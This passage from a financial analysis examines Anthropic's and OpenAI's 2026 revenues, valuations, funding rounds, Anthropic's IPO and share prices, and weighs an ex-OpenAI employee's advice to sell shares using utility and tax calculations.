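For investors to earn 10% a year, Anthropic has to be worth about $2.4 trillion in five years, which at the same multiple means $121 billion of profit. The revenue needed depends on Anthropic's profit margin. The table excludes tax and any new shares, both of which would make the target harder to reach.

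| Profit as a share of revenue | Revenue needed in five years | Yearly growth from $80 billion |
|---|---|---|
| 15% | $805 billion | 59% |
| 30% | $403 billion | 38% |
| 40% | $302 billion | 30% |

The first row uses Anthropic's adjusted margin for the third quarter, at which the company would need to increase its revenue tenfold in five years. Growing 38% a year for five years is also hard for a company this large, but much of that growth could come early. If Anthropic doubled its revenue in the first year, it would reach $403 billion by growing 26% a year over the next four.

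PitchBook had earlier calculated that Anthropic's previous valuation of $965 billion required 2030 revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion and gross margins of 40% to 50%. With margins below 35%, it thought the company would be worth 70% to 81% less.

The costs may be harder to get right than the growth. With a gross margin of 80%, a company that keeps 30% of revenue as profit can spend 50% on research, staff and other costs. If 37% still went on computing that didn't serve customers, only 13% would be left for salaries, sales and other overheads. Research computing would therefore have to grow more slowly than revenue for years.

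Anthropic can manage that while its revenue is multiplying, as it did in the year to September. It becomes much harder once growth slows, because if Anthropic cuts research it could lose the lead that brings in the revenue. Anthropic also hopes to automate its research, which might let it get more research from each dollar or might tempt it to spend even more. Ho's doubt about training costs therefore still applies to a $1.5 trillion valuation, though revenue looks far better than "never quite catches up" suggests.

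### OpenAI's reported results

Ho's shares are in OpenAI, whose figures are worse and less certain. Its draft prospectus was still confidential in November, so its 2026 figures come from press reports about documents it gave to investors.

OpenAI's audited accounts for 2025 leaked to the journalist Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified them. Cape Fear Advisors' *Anthropic, Adding It Up* puts OpenAI's revenue at $13.07 billion and its costs at $34 billion, for an operating loss of $20.9 billion. Close to half of those costs were payments to Microsoft, OpenAI's largest supplier of computing power. The net loss was $60.4 billion.

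OpenAI reportedly had revenue of $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026, almost 50% more than in the second. But its adjusted operating loss also rose, from $10.1 billion to $10.9 billion.

| Third quarter of 2026 | Anthropic | OpenAI (reported) |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $17.0 billion | $10.0 billion |
| Growth on previous quarter | 47% | Almost 50% |
| Adjusted operating result | Profit of about $2.5 billion | Loss of $10.9 billion |
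| Adjusted operating margin | 15% | −109% |

OpenAI's adjusted loss leaves out $2.6 billion of pay in shares, according to 金融界's *OpenAI季度营收暴增近50%至百亿美元，但亏损仍在扩大* (2026), which cites The Wall Street Journal. Including it brings the loss to about $13.5 billion. The article warns that an operating loss is different from cash spent, so these figures don't show how quickly OpenAI is using up its cash.

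Dina (2026), in *OpenAI revenue hits $10bn a quarter as its adjusted losses widen*, repeats the Journal's judgement that OpenAI "remains far off from profitability". But OpenAI's adjusted loss per dollar of revenue fell from $1.50 in the second quarter to $1.09 in the third. The reported figures imply that its adjusted costs grew about 24% between those quarters, while its revenue grew almost 50%. If both rates continued, OpenAI would break even on this measure in about a year.

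That is a lot to conclude from one quarter. Augment's *Anthropic's S-1* cites an earlier report by The Information that put OpenAI's first-quarter revenue at about $5.7 billion and its operating margin at about −122%. If the figures for all three quarters define operating margin the same way, OpenAI's margin worsened in the second quarter, then improved in the third.

There is also some reason to doubt OpenAI's account of its growth. According to Landymore (2026), in *OpenAI Is Sustaining Enormous Losses*, the company reported annualised revenue of about $50 billion in October, a month after telling investors it was about $70 billion. Third-quarter revenue annualises to $40 billion, so for a company growing this fast, only the lower figure is believable.

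Under Ho's formula, OpenAI's March valuation of $852 billion requires about $43 billion of yearly profit. OpenAI was losing about that much, annualised, so its annual result would have to improve by roughly $86 billion. With the same assumptions as for Anthropic and a 30% profit margin, OpenAI would need about $229 billion of yearly revenue after five years. Starting from $50 billion, that is growth of 36% a year, almost the same as Anthropic needs to justify a $1.5 trillion valuation, but OpenAI would have to reduce its costs much more relative to revenue.

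On these figures, Ho's description of a cost race fits OpenAI, his former employer, much better than it fits Anthropic. OpenAI's revenue was growing fast but was still less than half of its costs.

### What one lab's accounts can't show about another

Anthropic's results show that a frontier lab can cover its costs while training new models, but not that OpenAI will. Anthropic grew by selling coding tools to businesses, whereas OpenAI started with a consumer chatbot that many people use for free. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said that its business sales doubled in the third quarter and now provide more than half of its revenue. But OpenAI still has to serve its free users, and in August it expected to earn only about $1 billion a year from showing them advertisements.

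The two companies may also count revenue differently. Anthropic records sales gross, including the cloud companies' share. A lab that excluded that share would report lower revenue and a higher margin for the same profit. Outsiders can't adjust for this properly, or compare the two companies' computing commitments contract by contract, until OpenAI publishes a prospectus.

The labs' results aren't independent either. OpenAI's business sales doubled in the same quarter that Anthropic's growth slowed, and some customers had probably moved from one to the other. An investor could conclude from Anthropic's accounts that selling AI models is a good business and still be right to sell OpenAI shares, because Anthropic is winning the customers that OpenAI needs.

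## Selling or holding: share sales and prices from August to December 2026

OpenAI staff who read Ho's advice in July 2026 did not have these accounts. They had to guess how likely the share price was to rise and decide how much they could afford to lose if it fell.

### When it pays to hold

Suppose an employee has $700,000 of shares, about as much as Ho, and the shares will either double to $1.4 million or halve to $350,000. If the chance of doubling is p, the average result of holding is:

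p × $1,400,000 + (1 − p) × $350,000

This comes to $700,000 when p is one third, which is the break-even chance for someone who cares only about the average.

Economists often model a more cautious person with logarithmic utility, which means that satisfaction rises with the logarithm of wealth. Going from $350,000 to $700,000 then adds as much satisfaction as going from $700,000 to $1.4 million. If the shares are everything the employee owns, holding is better than selling only when:

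p × ln 2 + (1 − p) × ln ½ > 0

That requires a chance of doubling above one half.

Few people have all their wealth in one company, and other savings make the risk easier to bear. The table shows how likely the shares must be to double for a person with logarithmic utility to be indifferent between keeping all $700,000 of them and selling them all.

| Other savings | Shares as part of total wealth | Chance of doubling needed |
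|---|---|---|
| None | All | 50% |
| $700,000 | Half | About 42% |
| $6.3 million | A tenth | 35% |
| Very large | Almost none | 33% |

Current employees risk more than their savings, because their salaries also come from OpenAI. A crisis that halved the share price could leave them without jobs too.

Employees can also sell only some of their shares. For someone with logarithmic utility and no other savings, the best fraction to keep is 3p − 1. If the chance of doubling is one-half, the employee should keep half and will end up with either $1,050,000 or $525,000, a gamble worth as much to them as a certain $742,000. Ho's post didn't say how much to sell, but many of his colleagues could have justified selling part of their holding more easily than selling all of it.

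Tax doesn't change the answer if the same rate applies to the whole sum whenever the employee sells, because it reduces every outcome by the same proportion. It matters more if waiting lowers the rate. The top US federal rate is 37% on short-term gains and 20% on gains from assets held for more than a year, leaving aside surcharges and state taxes. In the extreme case where the whole $700,000 is a taxable gain, selling at once leaves $441,000. Waiting for the lower rate leaves $1.12 million if the shares double or $280,000 if they halve, so holding is better on average if the chance of doubling is above 19%. A recent recruit would usually save much less by waiting, because US tax law normally treats stock given as pay as income when the employee receives it, and counts only later growth as a gain.

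### The August tender

On 10 August, eleven days after Ho's posts, news broke of a $7 billion tender that let his former colleagues at OpenAI sell shares at the March valuation of $852 billion. Newsquawk's *OpenAI reportedly buys back USD 7bln of employee shares* describes it as a buyback, which would mean OpenAI itself paid for the shares. Outside investors bought the staff shares sold in 2024 and 2025.

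If OpenAI was the buyer, the tender is weak evidence that the company was worth $852 billion, because a company buying shares from its staff is partly rewarding them, while an outside fund that pays that price is risking its own money. A buyback would also have used cash when OpenAI was losing about $10 billion a quarter.

Buying back overpriced shares transfers money from the holders who stay to those who sell. Here the effect would have been small, because the $7 billion was about 0.8% of OpenAI at the March valuation. Even if the shares were worth half the March price, the remaining shareholders would have lost less than 1% of the value of their holdings.

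OpenAI does not appear to have published the rules on who could sell, including whether former employees qualified. If it kept the two-year requirement from its earlier tenders, Ho couldn't take part. Eligible colleagues had the choice he wanted, and by early December no later staff sale had been at a higher price.

### OpenAI's search for new money

In September OpenAI began seeking new investors at a much higher price. Dina (2026), in *OpenAI eyes a private round at a $1.5tn valuation*, reports that investors had offered a valuation of $1.2 trillion and that OpenAI thought it was worth $1.5 trillion. The Financial Times later reported that the company had set out to raise $30 billion at a valuation of at least $1.4 trillion.

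By late October OpenAI had cut its target valuation to $1.25 trillion because investors would not pay the earlier price. Investors from the United Arab Emirates and the investment firm Coatue were leading the round. *OpenAI funding round valuation cut to $1.25tn as UAE and Coatue lead* (Dina, 2026) reports that people close to the talks called it an "opportunistic" bridge to an IPO. *OpenAI Just Raised $11 Billion at a $1.25 Trillion Valuation* (Ehsan, 2026) reports that the company secured its first $11 billion at the lower price in early November.

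| Date in 2026 | Sale or target | Amount | Valuation |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | New shares | $122 billion | $852 billion, post-money |
| August | Staff shares | $7 billion | $852 billion |
| September | Target for new shares | $30 billion | At least $1.4 trillion |
| Late October | Revised target | Up to $30 billion | $1.25 trillion, pre-money |
| Early November | First part of the round | $11 billion | $1.25 trillion |
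| 1 December | Round still open | Up to $20 billion | $1.25 trillion |

OpenAI's funding round had still not closed at the start of December. On 1 December, the Financial Times, citing six people familiar with the fundraising, reported that OpenAI had cut its target to at most $20 billion and given investors more time to commit (summarised in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Struggles to Close $20 Billion Funding Round as Investors Balk*). One financial adviser said that none of their wealthy clients had shown interest, and that there had been "lots of arm twisting" with existing investors.

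Investors who already own a lot of OpenAI stock have a reason to buy more at a high price, because this supports the value of their existing shares. Several of the expected participants, including SoftBank and MGX, were existing shareholders. Their $11 billion, which bought less than 1% of the company, is therefore weaker evidence for the $1.25 trillion valuation than the same sum from new investors would be.

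Anthropic's spring tender attracted too few sellers, which suggests its price was too low, while OpenAI's shortage of buyers suggests its price was too high. To raise the full $20 billion in November, OpenAI would probably have needed a price below $1.25 trillion, though that price could still have been well above $852 billion.

Rising losses are one likely reason for the weak demand, and OpenAI's high price relative to its revenue is another. Its annualized third-quarter revenue was $40 billion, so a $1.25 trillion valuation was about 31 times revenue. Anthropic's IPO valued it at about 22 times revenue on the same basis, and Anthropic was close to breaking even. To justify the price, OpenAI told investors to expect revenue to grow from $35 billion in 2026 to $105 billion in 2027, and said that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, nearly 100 million of them paying.

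OpenAI will probably have to ask investors for more money soon. The Information reported that the company was on track to burn $45 billion of cash in 2026. At that rate, even a full $20 billion would last just over five months, though OpenAI also had money left from March.

### The delayed IPO

OpenAI had expected to go public in 2026 but has moved its IPO to the first half of 2027, according to EconoTimes' *OpenAI Delays IPO to First Half of 2027 as Fundraising Continues* (2026). Two investors told the Financial Times that OpenAI might have to go public at a valuation below $1.25 trillion unless opinion of AI companies improved.

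The delay hurts Ho because he may have to wait longer to sell his shares. If OpenAI had listed in September 2026, a standard 180-day lockup would have let him sell at about the end of February 2027. With a listing between January and June 2027, he would have to wait until between July and late December 2027, unless OpenAI released staff from the lockup early. He didn't mention the risk of postponement in his posts. That risk is another reason cash in August was worth more to an employee than shares with the same nominal value.

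Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, told Semafor in November that demand for AI shares far exceeded supply, according to Stan (2026), in *Anthropic shares close 17% above their IPO price*. His statement was hard to reconcile with OpenAI's unfilled funding round, but it fairly described what was happening at Anthropic that week.

### Anthropic's listing

Anthropic (2026) set its IPO price on 18 November at $83 a share, above its planned range of $70 to $78. It offered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion, and broke the IPO record of $75 billion that SpaceX had set five months earlier.

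The banks then used their option to take another 147 million shares, which brought the IPO to $93.5 billion. Anthropic also sold $26 billion of shares privately, at the IPO price, to seven technology companies: AMD, Broadcom, Google, Micron, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC (Anthropic, 2026). All seven make chips or sell computing power, so they can expect some of the money to come back as orders. But they supplied only about a fifth of the $119.5 billion total, and most of the rest came from investors with no such motive.

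Anthropic's co-founders sold about 24 million shares in the IPO, 2% of the offering, for just under $2 billion. Insiders who thought $83 a share was far too high would have wanted to sell more. But founders who sell a lot of stock at an IPO tend to frighten buyers, so the small number isn't strong evidence of confidence.

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November at $111.50. The price soon reached $114.99 (CBS News, *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO*, 2026) but closed at $97.17, 13% below the opening price. The next day the shares fell another 8.5% (Almazora, *Anthropic stock sinks 8.5% as AI selloff swamps record-setting IPO*, 2026).

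| Date in 2026 | Price | Compared with the IPO price |
|---|---|---|
| 18 November, IPO | $83.00 | |
| 19 November, high | $114.99 | +39% |
| 19 November, close | $97.17 | +17% |
| 20 November, close | About $89 | +7% |
| Following week, low | $73.85 | −11% |
| 30 November, close | $106.45 | +28% |
| 4 December, high | $124.17 | +50% |
| 7 December, close | $115.68 | +39% |

The late-November figures come from AiSeek's *Anthropic closes at $106.45, its highest price since its Nasdaq listing* (2026), and the 4 December high from TMTPost's *Anthropic股价盘中创上市新高后迅速转跌，跌幅扩大至5.5%*. That morning, the price dropped to $114.44 within minutes.

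The shares rose 68% from their low to their high in less than two weeks, and Anthropic published no quarterly results in that time. Its long-term prospects can hardly have changed that much, so neither the bad week nor the good week that followed is much evidence for or against Ho's claim.

Some of the buying may have been unrelated to Anthropic's prospects. The company is due to join the Nasdaq-100 on 21 December, and funds that track the index will have to buy the shares whatever the price. The German market report *IPO-Absturz vergessen* (2026) suggested that this could raise the share price further. Five US state leaders wanted to delay the company's entry into a major index because its share price was so volatile, according to a Reuters report cited in Moadel's *Anthropic Has Jumped 20% Since Its First Close in November* (2026).

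### Why Anthropic has several market values

News reports since Anthropic's listing have valued the company at from $905 billion to more than $2 trillion. The valuations differ partly because the share price has changed, and mostly because the reports count different numbers of shares.

The $1.5 trillion valuation at the IPO price is "fully diluted", according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). This means it also counts shares the company may still have to issue, for example to staff with options or lenders with convertible notes. Dividing $1.5 trillion by $83 gives about 18.1 billion shares. At the first day's high, those shares would be worth $2.1 trillion, the source of reports of "more than $2 trillion".

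Google Finance's *Anthropic PBC (ANT) Stock Price & News* showed a market value of $1.27 trillion and a share price of $96 that day, which implies about 13.2 billion shares. The missing 4.9 billion are presumably shares that Anthropic had not yet issued, and Amazon's notes could account for 1.84 billion of them.

Moadel gave the lowest figure, valuing Anthropic at about $905 billion on 8 December, when the shares were at about $117. That implies only 7.7 billion shares. Google Finance listed 7.58 billion shares outstanding on the first day, and adding the banks' extra 147 million gives almost the same number. Anthropic has more than one class of share, so this count probably leaves some classes out.

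| Shares counted | Value at $83 | Value at $97.17 | Value at $115.68 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7.7 billion | $0.64 trillion | $0.75 trillion | $0.89 trillion |
| 13.2 billion | $1.10 trillion | $1.28 trillion | $1.53 trillion |
| 18.1 billion | $1.50 trillion | $1.76 trillion | $2.09 trillion |

Private valuations normally use the fully diluted share count, so the bottom row is the one to compare with Anthropic's $965 billion in May or OpenAI's $1.25 trillion. Each Anthropic share was worth far more than at the time of Ho's posts, although comparing Moadel's $905 billion with the May valuation would suggest that the company had lost value.

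### What Anthropic's holdouts gained

Anthropic staff who chose not to sell in the spring tender made large gains. The company's valuation rose from $350 billion at the tender to $1.5 trillion at the IPO, or 4.3 times as much. The price per share rose less, because part of the increase was new money from investors.

The February funding round added $30 billion to Anthropic's $350 billion valuation, bringing it to $380 billion. In May Anthropic raised $65 billion at a valuation of $965 billion including the new money. This valued the existing company at $900 billion and each share at about 2.4 times the tender price. Excluding the money raised in the IPO, the $1.5 trillion valuation was a little over 40% higher than the $965 billion in May. A share at $83 was therefore worth about 3.4 times the tender price, or somewhat less if Anthropic issued other shares in the meantime.

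On that estimate, the tender price was equivalent to about $24 per current share. Forge Global, a marketplace for private shares, lists a price of $259.14 for one of Anthropic's earlier rounds. Anthropic must have split its shares since that round, because 18.1 billion shares at $259.14 would be worth $4.7 trillion. A ten-for-one split would turn $259.14 into about $26, close to the $24 estimate.

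An employee who kept $100,000 of shares in April would have had around $340,000 at the IPO price, $300,000 at the late-November low and $470,000 on 7 December. Anyone who followed advice like Ho's in the spring would have missed most of that gain. Later prices also count against his July claim. Anthropic's last valuation before his posts was $965 billion, in May, and by 7 December each share was worth about twice as much as in that round.

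### The lockup at Anthropic

Most of those gains were still unrealized. Staff could sell 10% of their shares on the first day of trading, according to *Dario and Daniela Amodei ring the Nasdaq bell as Anthropic starts trading* (Dina, 2026). An employee with $700,000 of shares at the IPO price could have sold that 10% for about $82,000 at the first day's close, while the rest stayed locked up.

Ho had expected many staff to sell as soon as they could, and the early trading partly fits that. Moadel links the sharp swings of the first days to newly unlocked shares reaching the market. But AI shares worldwide were falling at the same time, so it is hard to tell how much of Anthropic's fall came from staff selling. Within two weeks, buyers had absorbed whatever staff sold and pushed the price to a record.

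A larger test will come when another 165 million shares leave the lockup, which Moadel writes will happen soon. They were worth about $19 billion at the 7 December close and would increase the number of shares sold in the IPO by about 15%. Anthropic and its banks presumably chose to release shares in stages because this makes a sudden collapse less likely than if everyone could sell on the same day. It also means the effect Ho predicted could arrive as a slow drag on the price.

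Only about 6% of Anthropic's fully diluted shares were sold in the IPO. Until far more shares can trade, a fairly small group of buyers sets the price for everyone. Demand was strong, but most of the fund manager Vanguard's self-directed clients stayed out of the IPO, according to Almazora. Five analysts rated the shares a "buy" on the first day, with an average price target of about $116, which the shares reached in about two weeks.

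### SpaceX

SpaceX is the only other owner of a frontier lab to list in 2026. It raised $75 billion in June at a valuation of $1.765 trillion, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*. By 3 August, four days after Ho's advice, its shares had fallen at least 42% from their first-week peak.

Ho could have cited SpaceX as an example of what he feared. Its employees' shares were still worth much more than at their last private sale, but many employees could not have sold near the peak. A holder who measured their wealth by the first week's price would have felt they had lost close to half of it.

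SpaceX is a poor test of whether AI labs are overvalued, because investors were also buying a rocket business and the Starlink satellite internet service, and they disagreed about the value of those too. It better illustrates how far the price of a huge company can move when only about 4% of its shares trade. Smalera points out that prices in private share sales usually draw a similar objection, because a few deals set the value of a whole company. Listing on a stock exchange does not solve this problem if the company sells only a small fraction of its shares.

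### The autumn fall in AI shares

Anthropic went public during a severe fall in technology shares. Between 6 October and 20 November, Nvidia fell 47.5%, the Nasdaq Composite 17.9% and the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, 11.6%, according to *Nvidia shares plunge as Anthropic can't stop the AI selloff* (Bomey, 2026). On 20 November alone, Nvidia fell 14%. *Anthropic Shares Tank After Huge IPO As the Nasdaq Erases 2026 Gains* (Slashdot, 2026) reports that the Nasdaq dropped more than 3% that day, erasing its gains for the year.

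The fall spread beyond the United States. SoftBank, one of OpenAI's largest investors, lost 14.5% in Tokyo that day, and Taiwan's stock market lost 6.7%. Dina (2026), in *Anthropic shares fall over 10% as its total raise hits $119.5bn*, repeats several explanations from Bloomberg. Investors doubted that Nvidia would keep supporting the rest of the AI industry after its chief executive, Jensen Huang, left. They also worried that the Democrats' victory in the midterm elections would make data centres harder to approve, and that Apple was planning its own AI agent.

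None of these is quite Ho's argument. He worried about cheap rival models and endless training costs, and only Apple's plans involve competition. A new agent from Apple would threaten the labs' products, but Apple isn't the low-cost imitator he had in mind. The fear that the industry depends on Nvidia's money overlaps with his point about debt, because a lab with large commitments and no profits needs continued financing.

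Nvidia's shares also fell. They recovered a little after 20 November but were still about 45% below their early October price on 7 December. Ho had named Nvidia as one of the winners, but he was describing who was making money, not recommending shares, and he could not have foreseen Nvidia's change of leadership. Still, an OpenAI employee who sold shares in August and put the money into Nvidia at its early October price would have lost almost half of it by 7 December.

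By early December, AI companies' share prices were diverging more sharply. Between 19 November and 7 December, Anthropic gained 19%, while Nvidia fell 10% and the software and cloud company Oracle fell 14%. CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing power, barely moved. Over those few weeks, investors preferred the frontier lab to some of its suppliers, the opposite of what one would expect from Ho's argument.

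### Scoring Ho's forecast

Ho said that OpenAI could plausibly halve in value after its IPO and was unlikely to double. OpenAI has not had an IPO, so events in 2026 could not prove that forecast right or wrong. Its valuation rose in November, but it also had difficulty raising money, which makes a fall look more likely.

His advice to take part in tender offers can be judged a little further, because colleagues could follow it in August. The $1.25 trillion valuation excludes the new money, according to AiSeek's *OpenAI cuts proposed valuation by $150 billion to $1.25 trillion* (2026), so it covers roughly the same shares as the $852 billion valuation in March. The share price therefore rose about 47%. The table compares selling $700,000 of shares in August with keeping them, before tax and ignoring any further share issues.

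| OpenAI's later value | Shares kept since August | Compared with selling |
|---|---|---|
| $2.5 trillion | $2.05 million | +193% |
| $1.25 trillion | $1.03 million | +47% |
| $852 billion | $700,000 | No difference |
| $625 billion | $513,000 | −27% |

On paper, the sellers have so far missed out on about $327,000 for every $700,000 of shares they sold. But no employee is known to have sold at the $1.25 trillion valuation, and OpenAI was struggling to find enough buyers at that price. If OpenAI lists at that valuation and its shares then fall by 32%, the August sellers will have done as well as the holders. If the shares fall by half, the sellers will be clearly ahead and will have had their money for more than a year.

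Whether holding shares beats selling them depends heavily on the starting date. Suppose OpenAI lists at $1.25 trillion, 47% above its August valuation, and then either doubles or halves. Someone who kept shares from August would come out ahead on average if the chance of doubling were more than 12%. An employee deciding whether to sell at $1.25 trillion would need that chance to be more than one third. Ho could therefore be right about what happens after the IPO and still have given advice that cost people money if they sold in August.

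His forecast is also less pessimistic than it sounds, because somebody who thought OpenAI's valuation was exactly right could have written the same sentence about doubling and halving. If a share can only double or halve, its price is fair when halving is twice as likely as doubling. The same is roughly true in more realistic models. Consider a share with no expected gain or loss and a yearly volatility (a measure of how widely its returns vary) of 70%. Under a standard model of share prices, it has about a 26% chance of ending the year at half its starting price or less, and a 9% chance of at least doubling.

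Even if the share price halved or doubled after the IPO, that alone would therefore not show whether the shares had been overvalued or undervalued. If OpenAI's shares halved because cheaper models took its customers, or because training costs kept it unprofitable, the fall would support Ho's reasoning. If they halved along with every other technology share after interest rates rose, he would have been right mostly by luck.

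Anthropic's share price has so far counted against Ho's broader claim that the frontier labs were overvalued in July. Public investors paid over 40% more per share in November, during a sell-off, than private investors had in May. Ho had expected the stock market to value the labs more strictly than private investors did. The IPO valued Anthropic below the $2 trillion its most optimistic backers had hoped for, but the shares passed that level on a fully diluted basis within about two weeks.

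OpenAI's position is closer to what Ho described. Investors looked at its losses, offered less than it wanted and then hesitated even at the lower price. If OpenAI lists in the first half of 2027 with a standard lockup, staff will be able to sell freely starting sometime between about July and December of that year. The price they can get then will be the first good test of Ho's advice.
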